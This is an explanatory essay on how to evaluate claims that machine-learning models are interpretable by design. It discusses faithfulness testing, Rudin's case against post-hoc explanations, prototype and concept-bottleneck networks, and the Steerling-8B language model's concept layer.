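# How to evaluate claims that a model is interpretable by design

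## What "interpretable by design" means and what can be tested

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to examples, rather than a set of rules written by a programmer. Large models have billions of fitted numbers, called parameters, and a person can't tell from reading them why the model refused one loan applicant and accepted another. Post-hoc explanation applies a separate method to the trained model without changing it, such as drawing a heat map over an X-ray to mark the pixels that mattered to the prediction. Some researchers instead build models that they call interpretable by design, or inherently interpretable. They claim that people can see from the model's own structure how it reaches its predictions, without a separate method.

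That claim now extends to language models. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released one with eight billion parameters. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes the model as the "first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates" to the prompt, to concepts humans can understand, and to the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The company reported from its own tests that, on text held back from training, over 84% of the contribution to each token came through the model's concept layer. It also reported that scores on several benchmarks changed little when it removed the channel that bypasses the concepts.

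The model computes its output as a sum of contributions, which needs no experiment to confirm, but the claim covers more than the sum, and the rest needs independent checking. The concept layer holds about 33,000 concepts that the company's annotation pipeline drew from millions of documents and labelled before training, and about 100,000 that the model formed during training. The 84% figure appears to count both, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction runs through the concepts that had labels from the start. The claim about training data also became weaker within six months. The announcement referred to training data that "drove the output". In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the technical paper on the same model, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) claim only to retrieve training texts that the model represents as similar to its output, and they state that they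 are not claiming these texts influenced it. They also limit inherent interpretability to "a targeted guarantee for specified attribution queries", which is much weaker than a claim that people can understand the whole model.

### Where the model ends and the explanation begins

The usual distinction depends on when interpretability is introduced. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call interpretability intrinsic when designers build it into the model's structure and post-hoc when someone creates a second model to explain an existing one. This distinction is useful, but it leaves out what a person looks at to understand the model. Pinto and Paquette (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, observe that even a linear model or a decision tree needs some explanation to connect its internal state to the user's understanding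 of it.

Suppose a bank scores applicants by adding 0.5 points for each year in the current job and subtracting 3 points for each missed payment. Missed payments matter six times as much as job tenure if importance is measured by the weights. But for an applicant with ten years in the job and no missed payments, tenure contributes 5 points to the score and missed payments contribute none. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, treat both weights and contributions as legitimate ways to interpret a linear model, since a weight measures sensitivity and a weight times a value measures a share of the score. Weights also depend on the units. If the bank records tenure in months, its weight drops to about 0.04 and every decision stays the same, which is why Du and colleagues warn against comparing weights on features with different scales.

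Wang and Wang also ran an experiment that shows how an explanation depends on the way a model's weights are read. They took a sparse linear classifier of handwritten digits and changed the weight of the top left pixel so that the score of every digit rose by the same amount. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but ranking pixels by weight times value now put the corner pixel first in every image. The share of images whose top-ranked pixel lay on the digit fell from 100% to 0%. They present this as a faithful explanation that looks absurd. It is faithful to the score of one digit, but the corner pixel cancels out when two scores are subtracted to explain why the model chose, for example, a seven over a one.

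Decision trees can also be hard to interpret. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, cite a study in which people who looked at a drawing of a decision tree tended to pick the top feature as the most important, which is not always correct. A large tree can be inspected in full but is too much to take in, so someone has to process it, perhaps by extracting a few short rules or by comparing two neighbouring leaves to find the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. A separate algorithm can do this after training, and the result is still true of the tree. Sokol and Vogt therefore prefer to judge an explanation by where its information comes from rather than when it is produced. An explanation can be truthful if it comes straight from the model and uses the model's own features, but there is no such assurance if it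 relies on an imitation model or a different representation of the data.

A model can have too many parts to be interpretable, even when each part is simple. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, say that researchers mostly judge inherent explainability by the rule "we know it when we see it", and they propose a stricter one. It requires an explanation, backed by evidence, of what each part of a model does and how the parts combine. A regression with five coefficients passes easily. In a regression with 10,000, each coefficient is still simple to describe, but saying that the terms are added together, while true, tells a reader almost nothing. Merry and colleagues applied their rule to PREDICT, a heart-risk model used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices, which has 12 predictors and 3 interaction terms. They drafted twelve statements about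 single predictors, four about groups of them and one about the whole model, using generative AI, and checked them by hand against the published model. The exercise therefore shows that a complete and accurate account can exist, but it did not measure whether doctors understand the account or benefit from it.

Pinto and Paquette conclude that evaluating a model's explainability always means evaluating explanations. This seems right for nearly everything discussed below. The bank's score is the extreme case because the formula is both the model and what the reader is shown, so only the reader's interpretation of it is left to test.

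### The model families

*Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) lists most of the families of models called interpretable by design. In each family, a person reads a different part of the model.

A sparse linear model multiplies a few features by weights and adds up the results, and a person interprets it by reading the weights. A scoring system does the same with small whole-number points, so a clerk can add them on paper. Both are interpretable only if the reader understands the features. Sokol and Vogt point out that a sparse linear model loses its interpretability when its inputs are the unintelligible output of a neural network.

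A decision tree puts each input through a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds a threshold, until the input reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds the prediction. A person can read the path as a chain of conditions.

Additive models give each feature a separate curve and sum the heights of the curves, which a person can read. If risk is high for the young and the old but low in between, for example, the curve for age is U-shaped, a pattern that a single weight cannot express.

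A prototype network is an image classifier that scores an input by its similarity to stored parts of training images. The person sees a patch of the new image beside the stored patch it resembles, with a similarity score.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as the wing colour and beak shape of a bird, and then predicts the final answer from them. Its designers train it to match labels for both the concepts and the final answer. A person reads the concept values and, if the last step is linear, their weights. A known problem is leakage, where a concept's value contains information beyond what the concept's name conveys.

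In a select-then-predict model, one part selects a piece of the input and another part predicts from that piece. The piece may be a few words of a film review or, for graph data, a few atoms and bonds of a molecule. A person reads the piece and takes it as the basis of the prediction.

Language models with a concept layer place something like a concept bottleneck just before the output. In Steerling-8B the layer sits between the main network and the step that gives each possible token a score. Madsen and colleagues write the score of a token y as

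ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the residual, the portion that belongs to no concept. The person reads a ranked list of concepts, and each named concept comes with a short label, a one-sentence description and some characteristic words.

### Faithful, plausible, useful, robust

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model actually computes. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a person, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right or the explanation faithful. Usefulness here means a measured gain in a person's performance on a stated task when they have the explanation. Robustness is the degree to which an explanation stays the same, or stays correct, under noise, retraining or deliberate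 manipulation.

These come apart easily. Picture a bank whose model refuses an applicant and shows the loan officer a reason.

- The reason is the exact path through an enormous tree, two hundred conditions long. It is faithful. The officer finds half the conditions bizarre and can do nothing with them, and one more pound of recorded income would have sent the applicant down another branch, to the same refusal with a different list.
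- A text generator writes "low income and recent missed payments", though the model went by postcode. The officer is convinced and learns nothing that improves a decision. A second run gives another reason.
- The screen highlights random boxes on the application form, and more of them when the model is likely to be wrong. Nobody would take the boxes for reasons and they change with every run, but officers who notice the pattern overrule the model at the right moments and make better decisions.
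- The screen names the applicant's account number as the reason in every case. Noise, retraining and tampering leave this explanation untouched. It is also false, unconvincing and no help.

The random boxes adapt a thought experiment from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), in which a system highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would perform better with these highlights, even though every one would misstate what the model did. This refutes Pinto and Paquette's claim that an explanation must be faithful to be useful, if the claim is about measured performance, though it is sensible advice on what to build. The two-hundred-condition path counts against their further claim that an explanation must be stable to be faithful, because when a model's behaviour changes abruptly between neighbouring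 inputs, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too.

Most tests of faithfulness use an intervention, a deliberate change to an input or internal variable to see how the output responds. In Madsen and colleagues' version, one predicts from the explanation alone how far the output score will move, Δ̂, then runs the model with the change in place and measures the actual movement, Δ. The explanation agrees with the model, within a tolerance ξ, if |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ. If the bank's display shows the postcode contributing −4 points, blanking out the postcode should raise the score by 4. Madsen and colleagues add that the test is valid only if training included inputs with such gaps, because otherwise the response may reflect only how the model handles unfamiliar input.

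Researchers often run two simpler tests instead of the full comparison. They test sufficiency by checking whether the highlighted part alone preserves the prediction, and necessity by checking whether changing that part alters it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will pass every such test on every input, and they recommend measuring the degree of faithfulness.

### The model and the world

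An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model that is wrong about its subject. Merry and colleagues say this of their own criterion, which requires only true statements about the model's behaviour. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the problem remains even when the model predicts very well. Accuracy is measured by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither comparison includes the mechanism that produced the outcomes, so even perfect accuracy and faithfulness don't show that the model has captured that mechanism.

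If the bank's model gives lower scores to people who have moved house often, a faithful explanation will report that. Finding out whether moving house causes anyone to default would require economic theory, other data or an experiment. Oh and Jin write about opaque models with post-hoc explanations, but their argument also applies to transparent models. A five-line scoring system can be just as wrong about causes, and its clarity may tempt people to interpret it causally.

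Researchers sometimes conflate the two questions. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, call an explanation unfaithful if it gives importance to features that carry no information about the correct label. But a model that has memorised accidental patterns in its training data may rely on such features. An explanation that names them is then faithful in the sense used here, and valuable for that reason.

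### How post-hoc methods came to be tested

In 2018 two groups at Google Brain tested popular heat-map methods, and many of the methods failed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the heat maps before and after. A map that describes what the model learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. They also trained models on shuffled labels, to more than 95% accuracy on the training images, and compared those maps with maps from properly trained models. Plain gradients and a method called GradCAM passed. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed, and their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that uses no trained model. With some other methods, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks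 of layers had been randomized, although the signs of the underlying values had become unrelated to the originals, a change that looking at the maps would not have revealed.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the pixels that each heat-map method ranked highest from both training and test images, trained a new model from scratch on what remained, and measured how far accuracy fell. Blanking out a random 90% of pixels cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% with it. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images being unlike the training data, not from lost information. Under this test, the basic heat-map methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels, and only two ways of combining many noisy maps clearly did. One weakness of the test is that the retrained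 model is not the model that the heat map described. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that the test favours blurry maps.

Researchers mostly exempted models interpretable by design from this treatment. Du and colleagues wrote in the same year that such models could provide "accurate and undistorted explanation", and Bhalla and colleagues still called their explanations "naturally faithful" in 2023. Cynthia Rudin encouraged the habit by arguing that high-stakes decisions call for such models because post-hoc approximations can misdescribe the original model. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) repeats her argument as a reason for its design. Yet Du and colleagues had counted attention, which assigns a weight to each part of the input, among the self-explanatory designs, and by 2020 several papers had cast doubt on whether those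 weights explain predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded more generally that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise" and must face the same tests as everything else.

Some designers have since run those tests on their own models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces HiT, an image classifier whose structure yields a map of the image patches behind each prediction, and applies the 2018 randomisation check to it. The maps changed substantially when random numbers replaced the weights, so they depend on what the model learned. But even a map that depends on every weight could highlight the wrong patches as the basis for the label.

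## The case that a faithful design needs no faithfulness test

The habit of exempting models that are interpretable by design from faithfulness tests rests on the argument that these tests measure the gap between a model and its explanation, and a model that serves as its own explanation has no such gap. The best-known version of this argument comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University.

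### When the explanation is the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) says that a post-hoc explanation is usually a second model, g, that imitates most of the behaviour of a black box, f. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. If g matched f on every input, nobody would need f, because g would give the same predictions in a form that people could understand. So if f is still needed, g must be wrong on some inputs. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong for one person in ten, and no one can tell which. Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

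Even perfect agreement on predictions wouldn't show that g is faithful, because g may compute them differently. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history, and don't use race. Both features correlate with race, though, so an imitation could predict fairly well from race and wrongly attribute a predicted arrest to the person being black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that race mattered in COMPAS. Rudin objects that the conclusion doesn't follow. COMPAS may or may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, and outsiders can't inspect the formula to find out.

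Her alternative is a model short enough to print in full. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced this one from Florida arrest records:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
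- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that the list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. For this list, f and g are the same object, so a test of their agreement would compare the list with itself. She writes that such models "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

She doesn't say that nobody should test them, but two later papers she co-wrote come close. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) says that interpretable models don't need SHAP or LIME, two popular post-hoc methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) refers to "the fact that faithfulness is given by construction" for these models.

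The first half of Rudin's argument is weaker than the second. The claim that explanations must be wrong holds for models that imitate the black box, but an explanation can also be a single true statement about the black box. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can confirm this by running the model again, and the statement doesn't make the model redundant. Rudin objects to such explanations on other grounds, for example that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. That makes them incomplete rather than false. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* offers more direct evidence of error by showing that post-hoc methods systematically disagree about the same prediction of the same model. But two methods may disagree because they measure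 different things, as weights and contributions do in the bank's score.

None of this damages the second half. Whether or not every post-hoc explanation is wrong, the rule list is a complete description of itself.

### Bad tests, extra costs and open dispute

People who hold this view can also point to problems with the tests. Hooker and colleagues found that most of the accuracy lost by blanking out pixels came from the blanked images being unlike those the model was trained on. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that the usual tests, which randomise a model's weights, alter its inputs or retrain it, each measure something different, so the same method can pass some and fail others.

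The rule list shows how a test can mislead even when every altered input is ordinary. The first rule applies to a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, and the explanation is that he is male and aged 18 to 20. A necessity test would change his sex and run the list again. A 19-year-old woman with five prior offences doesn't meet the first rule but does meet the third, so the prediction stays the same. The explanation then fails the test, although it states exactly which rule the model applied. This is a good reason not to score a rule list by necessity alone. The result is still informative, because a reader might otherwise conclude that the model would have made a different prediction for a woman with the same record.

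A more practical objection is that some developers of interpretable models might go back to black boxes if they had to run a battery of tests. Rudin doesn't argue this, but the premises come from her account of the field. Interpretable models take more computation and more expert time to build, many organisations have no analysts who can build them, and companies can charge for a secret formula more easily than for three printed rules. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) observes that most people who use machine learning never attempt an interpretable model. Meanwhile, the seller of a black box may face little scrutiny. Rudin notes that European data protection law leaves it unclear whether an explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful.

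The objection is reasonable if regulators test only models described as interpretable by design. If they hold post-hoc explanations to the same standard, the extra cost gives nobody a reason to switch. Rudin answers complaints about expense by arguing that, in high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed model, and that reply also applies here. She also suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would give vendors a strong incentive to call their models interpretable, so relying on the label without checking it would be risky.

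The remaining argument is that people can challenge a visible model directly. COMPAS doesn't take account of how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a printed formula, they could see it. People could also catch clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, a 130-question form has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error, against about 5% for a five-question form, and a defendant can recalculate a five-question score by hand. A faithfulness score wouldn't measure these advantages. But Rudin claims only that bias "can be" much easier to detect and debate in an interpretable model. Whether judges or defendants do find more errors is a question about usefulness, and answering it takes an experiment with people.

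### What Rudin and her co-authors concede

Rudin and colleagues are more cautious about what counts as interpretable than the slogan "interpretable by design" suggests. Their first principle is that an interpretable model obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the training problem as

minimise (1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

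where f is the model, the zᵢ are the n training examples, and C sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a lower penalty. For a table of medical records the penalty might count the number of terms in the model. For photographs that would make little sense, since nobody would find a classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels. The designer has to choose the penalty, perhaps revising it several times with experts in the field, and the authors admit that a solution won't necessarily be interpretable enough to use. The penalty is a stand-in for human understanding, and a model can score well on it and still confuse its readers.

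They also separate fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can follow, from partially interpretable ones, and they often prefer the former. Rudin's earlier paper describes a spectrum that extends to models with a single light constraint, such as a rule that the output must rise whenever one particular input rises. Such a rule is true of the model but explains very little about how it reaches a prediction. The 2021 paper explicitly sets aside human-computer interaction and robustness.

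The paper's largest concessions concern neural networks. In a prototype network, a person may be unable to follow how the network gets from the image to its features, though the authors think they can check by eye that it has picked out a particular feature. Some prototypes are bad. For example, a network that reads mammograms might store a patch of printed text, which helps on the training images but not on new ones. In models built on named concepts, predicting every concept correctly doesn't guarantee that information about each concept travels only through its own part of the network. The step from concepts to the final label often remains a black box too, and the designers of one such network used a post-hoc measure of variable importance to explain it. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that interpretable models need no post-hoc methods. That statement fits sparse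 trees and linear models much better than the neural networks the authors also apply it to.

### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that involved explanations. Eighteen had used inherently interpretable models, and nine of those had used nothing else. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked all 43 respondents how they had evaluated the correctness of the explanations, and allowed more than one answer.

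| Answer | Used only interpretable models (9) | Everyone else (34) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 5 | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 4 | 13 |
| Ran a user study | 3 | 4 |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 0 | 12 |
| Did not evaluate correctness | 0 | 8 |

Three of the nine also said they hadn't known how to check how good an explanation was. Seven said the method helped significantly with their goals, and the other two said it helped moderately.

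Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, read the missing metrics as a sign that these practitioners had no faithfulness problem to solve. Some of the nine noted that their model was inherently interpretable, and others seem to have thought the question was about usefulness to experts. That reading is plausible, but the practitioners could have given the same answers if they had assumed their models were faithful and never checked. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge can't establish faithfulness either, because it tests only whether experts find the explanations plausible.

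Nine people is also a very small sample, in which each person moves a percentage by 11 points. Even if the sample had been random, finding no metric users would be compatible with a true share of up to about a third. It wasn't random, and the paper acknowledges that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. The results also group all interpretable models together, although skipping the metric is much easier to justify for a ten-line scoring system than for a prototype network. The survey shows that some practitioners act as if Rudin's argument were right, which doesn't establish that it is.

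### Where the argument holds

The argument is sound when people see the whole computation. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a scoring system for sleep apnea that gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for high blood pressure, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. A patient who scores above 1 qualifies for a test. A 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a body mass index of 27 scores 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, so she qualifies. She can see that she wouldn't have qualified without the high blood pressure, and she couldn't learn anything more about how the model reached its result from a heat map or a perturbation experiment.

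Someone still has to check that the clinic's computer runs the table on the wall. Rudin and colleagues, making a different point, give an example of weights that begin 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and continue with many more small values. Rounding turns them into 5, 6 and a row of zeros. If the software used the original weights while the patient saw the rounded ones, the display would be an imitation model, and the small terms could together change a decision in a way the display couldn't account for. Comparing the two sets of weights is easy, but it is a faithfulness test. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between a model's formal properties, which can be checked by analysis or measurement, and properties that depend on the user, which require user studies. For a small scoring system, the analysis takes a few minutes.

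The argument covers much less of a neural network. Rudin and colleagues extend their exemption to prototype networks, because these show which part of an image they compare with which stored patch. The sum of the similarity scores is exact, but each score comes from many layers of ordinary network whose computation nobody sees. Jacovi and Goldberg's demand for proof applies most strongly here, because only the model's last step is visible.

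Garouani, Mothe and colleagues (2025) go further in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*. They claim that training a neural network with rules written by experts "overrides the need for explicit explanations" because people can be confident that the network will follow the rules. Barbiero and colleagues explain that this confidence may be misplaced, because a network that was only penalised for violations during training may still break the rules on new inputs. Even a network that kept every rule could still do anything in cases the rules don't cover.

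Even for a fully printed model, the argument establishes only that the explanation matches the computation, not that the inputs mean what a reader thinks they mean. Rudin describes a 1928 scoring system that predicted parole violations and gave people points for being a "ne'er do well". Anyone could add up the points, but whether a man counted as a ne'er-do-well depended on who filled in the form. Barbiero and colleagues note more generally that linear models and decision trees assume their inputs match human concepts but do nothing to ensure it. They add that this assumption rarely holds in practice, which is clearly right for pixels but seems too strong for columns such as age.

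Usefulness is also separate from faithfulness, since people may misread a short rule list or ignore it. Robustness is separate too. Rudin and colleagues argue that many problems admit a large set of almost equally accurate models, which they call the Rashomon set, and that this makes it likely that some accurate model is also simple. But if the set contains several simple models, retraining on slightly different records could replace one rule list with another. Each list would be a faithful account of its own predictions, but the same defendant could receive a different reason from each.

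## The case that the claim must be tested

People who want the claim tested are mostly thinking of neural networks, where readers see only part of the computation. They cite, for example, attention weights, which many researchers had come to distrust as explanations by 2020.

A typical early network with attention had a recurrent layer that read a sentence in order and produced a vector (a list of numbers) for each word. The network then gave each vector a weight and predicted from the weighted sum. Although the sum is exact, the weights don't reliably show which words mattered. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* that the recurrent layer carries information from one word to the next. In "the film was not good", the vector for "good" may also contain information about "not", so a large weight on that vector doesn't show that the model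 relied on the word "good".

They make the same point about networks that answer a question by writing a small program, such as find-max-num(filter(find())). The program is easy to read, but each function is a black box that may not do what its name suggests.

People draw two conclusions from cases like these. Some want to apply the same tests to every explanation, whatever kind of model it comes from. Others want the same standard of proof but would test only what the design doesn't already guarantee.

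### The same tests for every explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg want models called inherently interpretable to face the same tests as post-hoc methods because they are concerned with what readers of an explanation believe. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. They argue that if the explanation is convincing but false, this may be the worst case. Calling the model interpretable doesn't reduce the harm, and may increase it if it leads the judge to check less carefully.

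They add two rules for testing faithfulness. Testers shouldn't ask people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who understood the model well enough to answer wouldn't need the explanation. They also shouldn't compare an explanation with the correct answer, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too. Both rules make sense for a neural network, but the reasoning behind the first doesn't hold for a five-line scoring system, because a person can understand the whole model and check someone else's summary of it against the points table.

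Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that researchers took faithfulness for granted both with post-hoc methods and with models interpretable by design. They ask for a measurable definition of faithfulness that applies to every method of a given type, such as every method that ranks inputs by importance. This would stop designers from choosing whichever definition their own model meets. They would praise a company for choosing a linear regression because it is interpretable only if the company also measured how faithful the model's explanations were.

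Taken literally, the demand for identical tests leads to wrong verdicts on small models. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they describe without defending. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they always agree. Suppose a bank has two rule lists. One refuses people with debts above £10,000, then refuses anyone else who has missed a payment, and accepts everyone remaining. The other applies the same two rules in the opposite order. The lists make the same decision about every applicant, but someone with large debts and a missed payment gets a different reason from each. Under this assumption, both explanations would count as unfaithful, although each states exactly the rule that the list applied.

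Another assumption is that a model reasons similarly when it makes similar decisions about similar inputs, which does not hold for the bank's two-hundred-condition tree. The last is that each part of an input contributes independently of the others, which the rule about men aged 18 to 20 contradicts.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that no explanation will be faithful everywhere is similarly limited. They reason that an explanation approximates the model and therefore loses information, so it must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. This argument doesn't apply to a complete rule list, which doesn't approximate anything. These examples are consistent with their demand for equal standards but not with their demand for the same techniques.

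With neural networks, deletion tests can mislead when the altered inputs are unlike the training data. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues recommend also training the model on inputs with pieces missing, to prepare it for the test. Researchers have done this with RoBERTa and GPT-2, two general-purpose language models, without changing their architecture. This partly answers the complaint that faithfulness tests are unreliable, because a designer who can choose a model's structure can also train it so that the test works. But the developer must check that accuracy doesn't fall, and searching for the explanation that scores best is slow. An explanation selected for its score on one test may also do well only on that test.

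Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for more than faithfulness from interpretability claims in general. They want each claim to be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong, to be reproducible across runs and under perturbations, and to predict how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tried. Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a grammatical gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could then stand for "doctor" or for "male", and telling which would take a sentence unlike the training data, such as one about a female doctor or a male nurse. The difference matters because the model infers gender from profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor".

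Lee and colleagues grade four families of methods against these requirements, and none meets all three. They rate concept bottleneck models as falsifiable, perhaps reproducible and not predictive, while attention meets none of the requirements. These grades are their own judgements rather than experimental results, so they don't settle much about any particular model. But the requirements don't favour post-hoc methods. A printed scoring system easily meets the prediction requirement, since anyone can use it to work out the model's output for a new patient.

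### Testing only what the design doesn't guarantee

Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, agree with Jacovi and Goldberg about the standard but adapt the tests to the model. "Co-12" refers to twelve properties of explanations whose names begin with "Co". Nauta and Seifert distinguish between what follows from a prototype network's design and what someone still has to measure. The table shows this distinction for six of the twelve properties.

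| Property | Follows from the design | Needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The step from prototypes to the class | Whether the picture of a prototype shows what the network responded to |
| Completeness | The explanation accounts for the output | Whether people can predict the output from the explanation |
| Consistency | The same image gets the same explanation | Whether a retrained network gives similar explanations |
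| Continuity | Nothing | Whether slightly changed images get the same explanation |
| Contrastivity | A different class comes with a different explanation | Whether different prototypes match different places in the image |
| Covariate complexity | Nothing | Whether each prototype stands for one thing that people recognise |

The entry for correctness depends on a short formal argument. A post-hoc explanation e is separate from the model f, so someone has to compare them. In a prototype network, Nauta and Seifert say, e = f, because the model computes the class from the same similarity scores that it shows the user. But the network stores each prototype as numbers, and software has to turn those numbers into a patch of an image. The picture is therefore, in effect, a post-hoc explanation inside a model that is interpretable by design, and the design doesn't guarantee that the software picks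 the right patch.

The software used to display a model's prototypes can greatly change the explanation a user sees. ProtoTree is a decision tree whose nodes check for prototypes, and researchers tested it on photographs of birds. The original drawing method enlarges a coarse map of similarity values to the size of the photograph, and with it 35% of the prototypes didn't overlap with a bird at all. With a newer method, Prototypical Relevance Propagation, 0.5% didn't overlap with one. The drawing method doesn't affect the predictions, so a user could have got two very different explanations of the same decisions.

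A network may be relying on a branch or the sky, so a patch that falls on the bird isn't necessarily the more faithful one. Better evidence comes from an experiment on ProtoPNet, another prototype network. Researchers started with a random image and added pixels in the order each drawing method ranked them for a given prototype. The prototype's similarity score rose faster with the newer method, which suggests that it better identifies the pixels the network responds to.

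Nauta and Seifert also recommend tests in which the right answer is known in advance. One group of researchers made images of coloured shapes in which only a few shapes determined the label, trained a concept-based classifier until it was almost perfect, and checked whether its explanations contained those shapes. This works only if nothing else in the images predicts the label. Deletion tests also need care with prototypes. If a prototype stands for a car tyre and the tester hides only one tyre, the network can still detect the others, and the score may barely change. The tester has to hide every patch that strongly resembles the prototype, or a correct explanation will seem to fail.

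This approach avoids testing arithmetic that nobody doubts, but the phrase "correct by design" overstates what the design guarantees. Nauta and Seifert acknowledge that prototype networks deliberately leave the underlying neural network's calculations out of the explanation, so the equation e = f holds only from the similarity scores onward. If the picture is right, a user can rely on the explanation "this patch raised the score for heron", but the design does not guarantee the further conclusion that the network recognised a long beak. The recipe covers that conclusion under covariate complexity rather than correctness, so a developer who stops after the first row of the table will miss it.

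### A criterion that asks for evidence part by part

Merry and colleagues define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. They call a model explainable if an accurate representation exists that the audience can understand and that serves the purpose. They require evidence for each part of this definition, whatever the type of model, but do not prescribe a fixed set of tests.

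The developer first draws the model as a computational graph. Inputs, calculations and outputs are nodes, and arrows carry values between them, with weights where the model has them. The graph must not contain loops. Because a node can apply any function, the graph can represent regressions, trees and neural networks.

The developer then annotates pieces of the graph, each with a hypothesis and evidence for it. The hypothesis is a plain statement of what the piece does, for example that it makes risk lowest at age 50. If the piece computes β₁(age − 50)² + β₀ and β₁ is positive, the evidence can be a derivation showing that the slope, 2β₁(age − 50), is zero at 50 and that the curve bends upward. Where the mathematics is too hard, the developer can experiment instead, for example by removing the piece and seeing what changes. A heat map doesn't count as an explanation under this scheme because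 it isn't a statement about what the model does, though it can be evidence for one.

The annotations must provide two kinds of coverage. Structural coverage means that they account for every node. A node counts as covered only if the annotation includes all the arrows that leave it, so a developer can't describe one use of a value and ignore another. Compositional coverage means that further annotations explain how the pieces combine, up to a final one that runs from the model's inputs to its output.

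A regression with two variables, y = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1, shows how this works.

- The graph has three nodes, x₁, x₂ and y. One arrow runs from x₁ to y with weight 2, and another from x₂ to y with weight 3.
- One annotation says that x₁ contributes 2 for each unit, and another says that x₂ contributes 3. The evidence is the coefficients. Without the annotation for x₂, only two of the three nodes would have coverage.
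- A composition annotation says that the model adds the two contributions and a constant of 1.

If x₁ is 4 and x₂ is 5, the contributions are 8 and 15 and the output is 24. A reader who knew only the contributions couldn't rule out that the model multiplies them before adding 1, which would give 8 × 15 + 1 = 121. This is why Merry and colleagues insist on explaining how the parts are combined as well as the parts themselves.

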